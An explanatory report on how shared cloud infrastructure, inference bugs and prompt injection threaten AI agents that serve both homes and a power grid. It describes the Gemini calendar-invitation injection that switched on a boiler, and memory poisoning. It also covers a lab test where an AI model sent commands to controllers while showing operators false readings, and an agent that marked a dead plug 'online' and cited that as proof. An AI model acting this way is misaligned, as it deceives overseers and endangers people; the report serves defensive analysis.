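Each physical server at AWS has a lease, a temporary registration that AWS's management software must keep renewing. A server without a lease cannot host new virtual machines. Renewals need the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during the night while it was down. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that they timed out before it could finish. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the software stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which cleared the queue. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

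New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them without working connections. Automatic health checks on these machines alternated between failing and passing, so equipment kept dropping out of service and coming back. The extra work slowed the checking system until it triggered an automatic failover, which removed working capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

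The outage was a propagated failure within AWS but a common-cause failure for customers with no connection to one another. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that an hours-long outage in the same region four years earlier also began with DNS errors.

### Beds, banks and hospitals

The outage began in the middle of the night in the United States and at 7:48 on a Monday morning in Britain. Downdetector, an outage-tracking site, said more than 4 million users and a thousand companies had reported problems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025).

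Some of the affected users lost control of their beds. Eight Sleep sells a mattress topper for about $2,000 that heats, cools and tilts, and owners controlled it through an app that needed the company's cloud service. One owner could not change the morning alarm. Another wrote that their girlfriend's side of the bed had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and would not turn down. *The Verge*'s reviewer woke to find her bed stuck upright, according to *Eight sleep smart bed aws outage overheating offline*, a copy of the magazine's article. The loss of control is well established, since the chief executive apologised for it and the app had no offline controls. The evidence for overheating is weaker and comes mainly from owners' posts. The AI Incident Database lists the case, although the cause was a cloud fault.

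For most owners this meant a bad night's sleep. The same fault could injure someone who cannot get out of a hot bed without help.

Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland took several hours to restore their services (IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*). In a parliamentary answer, the British minister Ian Murray listed the Home Office, the tax authority, the benefits department and the driver licensing agency among those affected (Murray (2025), in *Amazon Web Services*).

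Reports from hospitals are less certain. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) relies largely on an unnamed hospital executive, who said that at least ten NHS sites had lost systems and gone back to paper. The executive thought some of the disruption might have had another cause, and NHS England said national services were unaffected. Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected* reported that several systems slowed at Tufts Medicine in Boston, which said that clinical care was never compromised.

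British financial regulators have since begun to treat this dependence as a risk to the whole financial system. Since 13 July 2026 they have overseen AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*).

### Three bugs that changed Claude's answers

People notice within minutes when a bank's website stops. They may take weeks to notice that an AI service is still answering but giving worse answers. This happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models overlapped. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives the company's account:

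- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.
- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some computer code contained syntax errors.
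- **Lost words.** An update exposed a hidden bug in a shortcut for finding the next words that the model scores highest, which sometimes dropped the best word altogether.

The first bug gave some users a run of poor answers and others none, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go to the same one. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bug lasted about a month, until 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

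A grid operator that had frozen its model version would still have been exposed, because none of these bugs was in the weights. To keep its agent's behaviour fixed, it would also have to freeze the software and hardware that run the model. Using different servers would have helped more. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud, where the first bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or Google's, where it affected at most 0.0004%. The other two bugs had no effect on either cloud.

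The software around a model can cause similar trouble. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced another set of complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected.

### How other people's requests can change an answer

All three Claude bugs were mistakes that engineers could correct. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that even when everything is working as designed, a model's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time.

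The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

A server processes requests in batches to make full use of its chips. With a large batch, each part of a chip can compute a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some parts would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several parts and add up the pieces. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next words have almost equal scores, they can change which word the model picks and therefore the text it builds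 on afterwards.

Thinking Machines asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the highest-scoring word every time. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd token, the model began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. When the researchers replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

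Household requests change the size of the batch, which can change the wording of the switching plan even though no text passes between the two jobs. This is interference in the strict sense, because one customer's activity alters another customer's result, and Rushby's rule for aircraft partitions would forbid it. Anthropic's misrouting bug was instead a defect in a shared component, and could have affected an operator even if it had been the only customer.

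Thinking Machines showed that answers vary, not that they get worse, and both birthplaces in its example are correct. But Anthropic's third bug shows that dependence on batch size can do harm. The faulty shortcut gave completely wrong results only with certain batch sizes and model settings, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand. The bug was an accident, but other customers' traffic could still affect who got a bad answer.

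If a grid operator's engineers test the agent on a quiet night, they test it with small batches, and the same question may get a different answer on the hottest evening of the year. Safety tests need to cover both conditions. After an accident, investigators may also be unable to reproduce the agent's plan unless they know what the server was doing at the time.

### What a shared cache can reveal

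Serving software can also let information leak between customers. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as an agent's standing instructions. The software can cache the intermediate results of processing that text and reuse them for any request that begins the same way.

Reused results arrive sooner, which leaks information about earlier requests. Suppose the grid operator's requests begin with the name of the substation that will be out of service. An attacker who shares the cache could send requests beginning with the names of different substations and time the replies. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone has recently asked about that substation. The attacker can therefore confirm a guess about the operator's text without seeing it.

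A bug that attached a cache entry to the wrong customer could do more damage, because the model might then answer the man at home using the operator's schedule. Heavy use by one customer can also push another's entries out of the cache and slow their requests, much as neighbouring cores on an aircraft computer can slow each other. Giving each customer a separate cache closes the timing leak, but the server then has to process common text again for every customer.

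### Why a busy evening delays the dispatcher

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from sending a request to receiving the answer is

average response time = 1 / (capacity − load),

where capacity is the number of requests the server can handle each second and load is the number that arrive. Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second. On an ordinary evening, households send 80 and the grid operator sends 5, so the load is 85 and the average response takes 1/15 of a second, or 67 milliseconds (ms). If a heatwave then raises the household load to 94, the total is 99 and the average response takes a full second. Household use has risen by less than a fifth, but everyone waits 15 times as long.

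The supplier could instead reserve a tenth of the server for the operator. The operator's 5 requests a second then have a capacity of 10 to themselves, which gives an average of 1/(10 − 5) seconds, or 200 ms, however many requests households send. Alternatively, the supplier could keep one server but let the operator's requests interrupt the others:

| Arrangement | Operator, ordinary evening | Operator, heatwave | Households, ordinary evening | Households, heatwave |
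|---|---|---|---|---|
| One queue for everyone | 67 ms | 1 second | 67 ms | 1 second |
| A tenth reserved for the operator | 200 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms | Queue keeps growing |
| Operator's requests go first | 11 ms | 11 ms | 70 ms | 1.05 seconds |

On an ordinary evening, the reservation makes everyone slower, because neither the operator nor the households can use the other's idle capacity. In exchange, the operator's average response time no longer depends on what households do. The fixed time slots on aircraft computers involve the same tradeoff. Households are worst off during the heatwave, when they send 94 requests a second to a share that can handle 90. The backlog grows by four requests every second until the supplier rejects some, and one of them may be the alert about the man's breathing machine.

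The 200 ms is only an average. Under the model's assumptions, about one request in 100 takes more than 4.6 times the average, or 0.92 seconds with the reservation, and there is no maximum. Guaranteeing a limit requires capping the work. For example, if no request needs more than 100 ms of processing on the reserved share, and the operator never has more than five requests outstanding, no request will take longer than half a second.

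The model also assumes that requests arrive at random and that the server handles them one at a time. A real AI server handles many at once, and a long switching plan takes far more work than a one-line answer. The operator's load also rises during a heatwave. If it goes from 5 to 9, the average time on the reserved share climbs to one second as well, so the supplier has to size the reservation for the operator's own peak load.

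### Ways to keep the dispatcher's agent working

Suppliers already sell reserved capacity. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* advises customers to run high-priority agents on separate resources and to buy a fixed amount of model capacity for those that need predictable speed. It also notes that all the agents in one customer's account draw on the same model capacity, so a utility's own office assistants could slow its planning agent even with no household involved. Reserved capacity can also help in some outages. In October 2025, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not get new ones. However, a running machine was of little use if its software needed the unavailable database.

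In the table, letting urgent requests go first looks better than a reservation, but it depends on the scheduling software working and on somebody labelling the requests correctly. During its outage, AWS held back jobs whose senders were not waiting for a reply, to make room for those whose senders were. Its advice on agents also aims to protect those that deal directly with users from surges in background work. This is sensible for most businesses, but an agent that monitors a breathing machine overnight counts as background work. Whether someone is waiting for a reply is a poor measure of how critical a request is, and customers who could choose their own labels would have a reason to mark everything urgent.

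Calculations that don't depend on batch size would remove one path for interference. In Thinking Machines' speed test, they increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42, though the company had done little to speed them up. A supplier could use these calculations only for critical customers. They make answers repeatable, so an agent that lists the wrong breaker will do so every time, but the mistake will be easier to find in testing.

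None of these measures helps if the whole service goes down, and a second model from the same supplier may not help either. In December 2025, a single network routing mistake disrupted Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet models for 78 minutes (Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025)). Backups also have to handle wrong answers, not just missing ones. In the October outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. It was designed to cope if the system that looks up account details failed, but that system kept responding with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

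A model on the utility's own computers can keep running through a cloud outage if nothing it needs is in the cloud. Such dependencies are easy to miss. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS database for analysis, could not run queries anywhere in the world for an hour and a half because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. Disconnecting the agent from the internet for a day would be a good way to find these dependencies. Homes need local controls too, and these can be simple. Within about a day of the outage, Eight Sleep began releasing a mode that lets its app adjust the bed over Bluetooth.

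As a last resort, people can do the work themselves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run without the internet, vendors or service providers (TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*) and to rehearse switching to manual operation (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*). The NHS executive said this switch can be awkward. Staff can plan around an outage they know will last an hour, but when nobody knows how long it will last, managers have to decide when to give up on the computers, and somebody later has to type in everything written on paper.

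CyberScoop quotes official guidance warning that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A dispatcher who has spent two years only checking the agent's switching plans may be slow to write one, and the agent is most likely to be overloaded on the same evening as the grid. Writing some of the routine plans themselves would keep dispatchers in practice, though the agent would then save them less time.

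## A calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

The outages and software bugs of 2025 were accidents, but an attacker can also turn an agent that is working properly against its user. Early that year, an attacker needed little more than the victim's email address to do this to Google's Gemini assistant.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested the version of Gemini in public use. It could read a person's email and calendar, open apps on their phone and operate smart devices in their home. The researchers sent their own accounts meeting invitations whose titles contained instructions for the assistant. Gemini then switched on a boiler, opened the windows of an apartment and turned on the lights, although the account's owner had not asked for any of this.

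### From a meeting title to a boiler

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A central model called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans each task and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone apps.

The attacker sends the invitation, which appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, unless the victim has chosen strict calendar settings. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini what is coming up that week. The calendar agent then fetches the event titles and passes them to the orchestrator, so the attacker's text enters the same input as the victim's request. In that text, the attacker instructs the assistant to act when the victim next replies politely. When the victim thanks Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator calls the home agent, which turns on the boiler.

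Google had built some separation into this design. Only the orchestrator could launch another agent, and each agent passed on only its output, not its working text. But the attacker needed only the output, because the calendar agent's job is to report event titles. Rushby's cutting test for aircraft computers would have found no forbidden connection, since the attack used a permitted one.

The invitation was a prompt injection, since Gemini followed instructions in text that it should only have read out. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) trace the weakness to the lack of any barrier between instructions and data. An ordinary computer can mark part of its memory as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. A language model's next action depends on its whole input, so a meeting title can influence it just as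 the user's request can.

The attacker had no permission to operate the boiler, but the victim had given that permission to Gemini. The command came from the victim's own assistant, so the home agent had no obvious reason to refuse it. Gemini was acting as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A supplier can address the prompt injection by trying to filter out hostile text, or address the confused deputy problem by limiting what the agent can do after reading it.

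Filtering is hard because hostile text need not contain instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds an attacker's guide, it installs the attacker's software, and the user's own request is the only instruction involved. A grid operator would face the same problem if it asked an agent to plan around a contractor's list of outages and somebody had altered the list.

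### How serious the researchers thought it was

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attacks with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need only a laptop (3) and the skills of a computer science graduate (2). They work at any time (3), require the victim's email address (2), take less than a day to prepare (3) and depend on something the victim does often (2). These scores average 2.5, and any average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

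Impact is the worst of four ratings, and a table then combines it with likelihood to give the overall risk:

| Attack | Disruption | Money | Safety | Privacy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a calendar event | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High |
| Opening the windows | Minor | Negligible | Severe | Critical | Critical |
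| Streaming the victim's video over Zoom | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | Critical | Critical |

The researchers rated the disruption from all the appliance attacks as minor because the victim can easily switch off the boiler or shut the windows. Their other ratings are less reassuring, since a burglar could climb through an open window and someone outside could take photographs. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high risk or above, but its list gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

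These ratings assume an ordinary user with ordinary appliances. If the man in his eighties ran his breathing machine from a smart plug that his assistant could control, the same kind of attack could kill him with no extra work by the attacker, and the scale would rate its safety impact as critical.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain if a supplier combined several defences, such as isolating agents from one another and asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside data. An attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised chips, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average likelihood would fall to 7/6, or about 1.17, which is rated "unlikely" on the scale. The risk would drop from critical to medium for the windows attack and from high to low for the boiler attack.

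That improvement is fragile because the "unlikely" rating ends at an average of 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and return the windows attack to high risk. An attacker who used AI to cut the preparation to under a month would add that point. The scores are also the researchers' estimates, not the results of attacks on a defended system.

### Google's fixes and the attacks since

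On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks, and they held back publication while it worked on defences. Google's statement, printed in the paper, describes three main changes. Gemini now requires the user's approval for potentially risky operations, including control of devices. It handles suspicious web links more strictly, and separate software checks for hostile instructions in what the assistant reads. Google says it tested the defences against the original attacks and many variations. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

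Asking the user for approval works well in the boiler case, because the victim is typing to the agent and would probably notice a request to turn on the boiler straight after asking about meetings. It works much less well for an agent that monitors a breathing machine overnight, because the person who must approve its actions is asleep.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another calendar attack, in which the attacker put the text in an invitation's description instead of its title. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the attack could get around the calendar's privacy controls and expose details of the victim's meetings. Google had fixed the flaw by then. Google describes defending against such attacks as a continuous effort, in which it keeps finding and cataloguing new ones. In guidance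 published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters for prompt injection, but they expect controls on an agent's input to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

An agent can also be too cautious to be useful. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out 17 short scenes in a home and asked AI models, in nine setups, whether to carry out an action in each. In 14 scenes the right answer was to do nothing, for example because the apparent command came from the television. The other three scenes were two genuine commands and a real fall. Most setups carried out no more than one of the 14 false commands, although one that relied on automatic transcripts carried out four. None of the nine raised the alarm for the fall. Eight carried out neither genuine command, and the ninth acted on only one.

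Three scenes are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the test used fairly small models. The test does show how a safety score can mislead, since a program that never did anything would have been right in 82% of the scenes. Such a program would not help the man at home, who needs an agent that ignores the television but still phones his daughter.

### Why one identity lets a coupon reach the grid

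Kim and colleagues observe that, by default, agents act under one identity that can access all the data and call any tool at any time. Text from the least protected source can therefore trigger the most powerful tool. If an agent that can edit a utility's outage schedule also reads supermarket coupons, an attacker who compromises the coupon website could change the schedule, even if the utility guards it with locked rooms and hardware keys.

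The routes by which planted text could trigger an agent's actions can be counted. Suppose a pooled agent reads six kinds of material that an outsider could tamper with. Five come from household work: emails, calendar invitations, web pages, shared files and coupons. The sixth is contractors' requests to have a line switched off. The agent can also take five consequential actions: buying things, operating home devices, messaging the family, sending a switching plan to the dispatcher and changing the outage schedule. Each pairing of an input with an action is a route, because text planted in that input could trigger that action.

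| Identity | Untrusted inputs | Actions | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Household only | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Infrastructure only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Splitting the agent into two identities cuts the total from 30 routes to 17. More importantly, ten of the 13 removed routes ran from a household input to an infrastructure action, such as from a coupon to the outage schedule. The other three ran from contractors' requests to household actions.

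The count covers the routes an attacker could try but doesn't measure how often they would work. The two routes left on the infrastructure side may also be the most dangerous of the original 30, because a planning agent has to take text like a contractor's request seriously. The number also stays low only if that side has few inputs. If the operator lets the planning agent read email too, its routes double from two to four.

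A single identity also makes an attack harder to notice afterwards. In the boiler case, the home agent's log would probably show a normal request from the victim's assistant, made moments after the victim typed something. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of the hijacked purchasing agent, the company checked the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent, and other agents have come to rely on its outputs. The records of the attacker's payments show a trusted agent doing its usual job, which delays detection. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help, because it has learned to treat that agent's activity as normal.

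The attacker may be a colleague. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete files and nothing checks whether the insider has it too.

### Planted text that waits

The boiler attack lasted only as long as one conversation. Memory poisoning lasts longer, because the attacker gets the agent to save something false or hostile in the notes it keeps between sessions. Nassi and colleagues did not test this, but they cite an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Gemini's long-term memory. As in the other attacks, planted text enters a conversation, but here it leads the assistant to write a note. The assistant then reads that note in later conversations, even if the user has deleted the original invitation.

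Nassi and colleagues rated the disinformation this could spread to a household as a low risk. Shared memory would make that risk considerably worse in a pooled agent. Suppose the agent reads a web page while shopping, and the page leaves a false note in its memory that line 12 will be out of service all summer. The note is irrelevant to the man at home. But in August, the planning job searches the memory for line 12, finds the note and drafts a switching plan that treats a live line as dead. By then the page may have changed or disappeared, and nobody at the grid operator would think to check the agent's grocery shopping for the cause. A filter that looks for suspicious commands may also miss the note, because it reads like an ordinary fact.

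A shared memory also undoes the split into two identities. Anything that can plant a note in it can influence what the other identity does after reading the note. The ten routes from household inputs to infrastructure actions come back, along with the three in the other direction, which brings the total back to 30. The attack now takes two steps instead of one, but the attacker can wait. Making the memory read-only for the household job would close those ten routes, but the household agent could no longer learn anything new about the man. Giving each job its own memory closes them and still lets the household agent learn about him.

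### What an agent's own identity can prevent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. An agent proves its identity with a secret key that no other agent has. The service it contacts checks a register of approved agents and their roles, and refuses any agent or key not listed. The agent checks the service's identity in the same way, so an impostor cannot pose as either one.

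Permissions can then be narrow and brief. Suppose a dispatcher asks the planning agent for a plan to isolate line 12. The plan requires a weather forecast, so the planning agent passes a helper agent permission to read forecasts for ten minutes and do nothing else. Under the guidance, delegated permissions like this should have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what to whom, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

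Services should check the permission at every request, too. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using approvals it stored when it started up. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, those old approvals still give access to customers' accounts.

These measures work well against theft. A thief may be able to use a shared key that never changes for months, and the operator cannot tell which agent leaked it. A ten-minute permission to read forecasts is almost useless to a thief. Delegation can also stop the insider with the firewall logs, if the updating agent acts with the permissions of whoever is asking instead of its own broad ones.

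These safeguards do much less against planted text. A cryptographic signature would not have stopped the boiler from coming on, because the command came from the right assistant, using a permission the victim had granted. Short-lived permissions limit when an attack can succeed, but the text in the invitation did not take effect until the victim's next reply, and a poisoned note could likewise lie unused until the planning agent next had its ten minutes of authority. An investigator could use the record of delegations to trace the mistake to the dispatcher and the planning agent, but not to find which of the thousands of sentences in the agent's input had caused it.

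Separate identities also lose much of their value if one agent trusts whatever another sends it. The guidance warns that when agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can affect A as well. Gemini's calendar and home agents were separate, but the orchestrator connected them by acting on the calendar agent's output. A grid operator could have the same problem if its planning agent accepted messages from the household agent, however well the planning agent's identity was secured. Kim and colleagues go further than separating identities and propose keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent with powerful permissions.

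### How much time network separation buys

If an attacker gains control of an agent or an office computer, the operator still has the barriers inside its network. Industrial sites usually divide their networks into zones, with firewalls between the office and the operational technology (OT) that runs physical equipment. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of how well such barriers hold against an AI intruder.

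*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test network, an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The models started with the boundaries of the network's subdivisions but no engineering documents. They achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set, and in the last test one model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, a figure that *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports.

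Firewalls, separate zones and security software slowed the models or raised alarms. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often found another way through. Separation gave the defenders time, but 16 minutes is not much if a person has to see the alarm, understand it and decide what to disconnect.

A real plant might do better or worse. The models relied largely on default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating, so an operator that had changed its passwords would have been harder to attack. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, which gives it some interest in an alarming result. In the nearest real case that Pogorelec mentions, the industrial security firm Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder in several Mexican government networks had used commercial AI, mostly Claude,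 to identify a possible route into a water system's controls. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached them.

In the laboratory, a single gateway in the plant's control software held open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found. Anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all 14, and the zones around it did little to prevent this because the gateway was supposed to communicate with those devices. An AI agent with standing access to both a household and a control room would be the same kind of gateway, and its operator would have configured the firewalls to let it through. A one-way link like those nuclear plants use is a stronger barrier because it leaves no path back to the equipment.

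Booz Allen's rules also required the models to get a person's approval before anything physical happened. A grid operator could adopt the same rule for its own agents, though an outside attacker would not follow it. The person giving approval also needs reliable information. In the laboratory, the model with access to the gateway found a way to send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings. A dispatcher's approval of a switching step is a weak check if it relies on such a screen. Before anyone touches the line, the crew should test it with its own instrument.

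## An agent that serves both a household and the grid

An agent that serves both a household and the grid may have to choose between the person at home and the grid operator. In the closest experiment so far, *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) told agents to restore a single house after a power cut the way an operator restores a network.

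The agents controlled simulated devices through Home Assistant, a free program that manages smart devices in millions of homes, and had more than 90 tools for reading and changing settings. The researchers labelled each device critical or non-critical. Critical devices could include water heaters, air conditioning and CPAP machines, which keep a sleeping person's airway open.

Each run had three stages. Before the power cut, the agent got four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none, and could use any warning time to charge an electric car whose battery would then power the house. During the cut, it decided which devices to keep running. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, with the wrong settings or not at all, and the agent had to restore them, starting with the critical ones.

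Nine models each faced 15 variations of the cut at each of the three warning times. Each model ran every case twice, once with the researchers' original instructions and once with a version that GEPA, an automatic method, had rewritten to improve performance, for a total of 405 pairs of runs. With the original instructions, the best two models, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Qwen3.8-27b, fixed 96% and 94% of the faults, and the worst, GPT-5-nano, fixed 20%.

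### Bug reports, a warm fridge and a false "online"

Some agents stopped doing their assigned job, which Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez call role drift. When GPT-5-nano received a disaster alert, it treated the alert as a software fault and wrote a bug report instead of preparing the house. During a power cut, other agents drafted automations for the next one.

One model, gpt-oss-20b, turned off the fridge although it was labelled critical. Another, GPT-5-mini, was trying to restore a television's plug, which had not reconnected. It sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then read the status back as proof that the plug was working. This hardly matters for a television, but if an agent did the same with the man's breathing machine, any alarm that relied on the recorded status would not go off, and nobody would phone his daughter.

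Agents also followed sound rules at the wrong time. The rewritten instructions prohibited charging the car while it was powering the house. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash kept following this rule after the power came back, so the car was left uncharged. An agent with two jobs has two sets of rules, so it has more chances to apply a rule where it doesn't belong.

Larger models might avoid some of these mistakes. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested medium-sized to large models, but not the largest. They chose these partly because some can run on a home computer when the internet is down. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests bigger models on 1,100 simulated household tasks, none of which involve a power cut. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed about 85% of them. It carried out 94% of simple commands but only 64% of the tasks that involved setting up a rule for later, such as turning on the stair lights whenever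 someone moves. Looking after a home overnight depends heavily on such rules.

### A fuller car battery and less power for critical devices

Every unit of energy that the car supplies to the house is one it can't use for driving. The researchers wanted the car to keep at least 30% of its charge so that the household could evacuate. The rewritten instructions made most agents save more of it, and critical devices went without:

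| Model | Critical demand met | Car battery left | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27b | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% | 94% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% | 96% → 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% | 81% → 89% |
| Gemma-4-31b | 96% → 88% | 8% → 18% | 82% → 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% | 56% → 29% |
| GPT-5-nano | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% | 20% → 13% |

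The other three models showed no clear change in either of the first two columns.

Qwen's averages obscure cases where the rewritten instructions reduced the critical demand met without changing whether the household could evacuate. With four hours' warning, Qwen met all the critical demand under the original instructions and left the car 38% charged, already enough to evacuate. Under the rewritten ones, it left the car 42% charged but met only 84% of the demand. With no warning, the rewrite lowered the share of critical demand met from 75% to 47%, and the car still ended up with 16%, about half of what the household needed.

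A combined score can hide this trade-off. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez score each agent's performance during the cut by averaging three figures: the share of critical demand met, the battery left as a share of the 30% reserve, and the share of device statuses reported correctly. With an hour's warning, Qwen scores about 77 under its original instructions, (77 + 53 + 100) / 3, and 76 under the rewritten ones, (55 + 80 + 93) / 3. The two sets of instructions look equally good, though unmet critical demand nearly doubles under the rewritten ones, from 23% to 45%.

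Even "critical demand met" is a doubtful guide to safety, because it measures the power supplied rather than the effect on people. If a house's critical demand consists of a 4.5-kilowatt water heater and a 0.3-kilowatt breathing machine, an agent that runs the heater and cuts off the breathing machine still meets about 94% of that demand (4.5 of 4.8 kilowatts).

The experiment used one unoccupied test home, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent would harm a real family. It does show that changing the instructions alone can greatly change an agent's priorities. The competing needs in the experiment all belonged to one household, which could at least choose for itself between a charged car and a cold fridge, but when the energy goes to the grid, someone else benefits.

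### The thermostats that Xcel locked

Utilities already control some household devices. In a demand response programme, a utility pays customers to use less electricity when supply is short. Xcel Energy gave Colorado customers a $100 credit for joining its AC Rewards programme, plus $25 a year, and in return it could adjust their smart thermostats on hot days.

On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver passed 90°F (32°C) and a power plant in Pueblo failed unexpectedly. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that 22,000 customers could not change their own thermostats for hours. One customer, Tony Talarico, had his stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some people said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). It was the first time in the thermostat programme's six years that Xcel had blocked customers from overriding its settings.

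Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the programme's membership, whereas KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) reports that 22,000 customers were locked out and that the programme has about 45,600 members across the country. Both can be right if Xcel locked every thermostat in the Colorado programme.

The customers had agreed to this, at least on paper. Boston 25 News reports that members could opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies. An Xcel vice president said the programme was voluntary and customers had chosen it for the incentives. But Talarico told Denver7 he had no idea Xcel could lock him out. The house belonged to his partner, so someone else may have accepted the terms. The account holder's agreement also determines how hot the house gets for everyone else who lives there.

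Advertising for these programmes emphasises the customer's control. As of August 2026, Xcel Energy promised on its enrolment page that members could "opt out of any event, any time", and didn't mention emergencies. Xcel may have dropped the exception for emergencies or just left it off the page, which isn't the full contract.

One company often works for both the household and the utility. Under Google's agreement for its Nest thermostats, the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the temperature in the customer's home. The terms of Colorado Springs Utilities let the manufacturer of a customer's thermostat control it on the utility's behalf. Neither arrangement needs a language model. The companies only follow a schedule, which the Google customer can override by turning the dial.

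An agent would have more discretion. It might know that the man overheats easily and ask the utility to leave him out. It could also talk him into staying in the programme, or comply on his behalf without asking him. On 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Coloradans to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher and put off using large appliances until after 10 p.m. Each household could ignore the request, but an agent that ran the house and also worked for Xcel might treat it as an instruction.

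### A home battery with two claims on it

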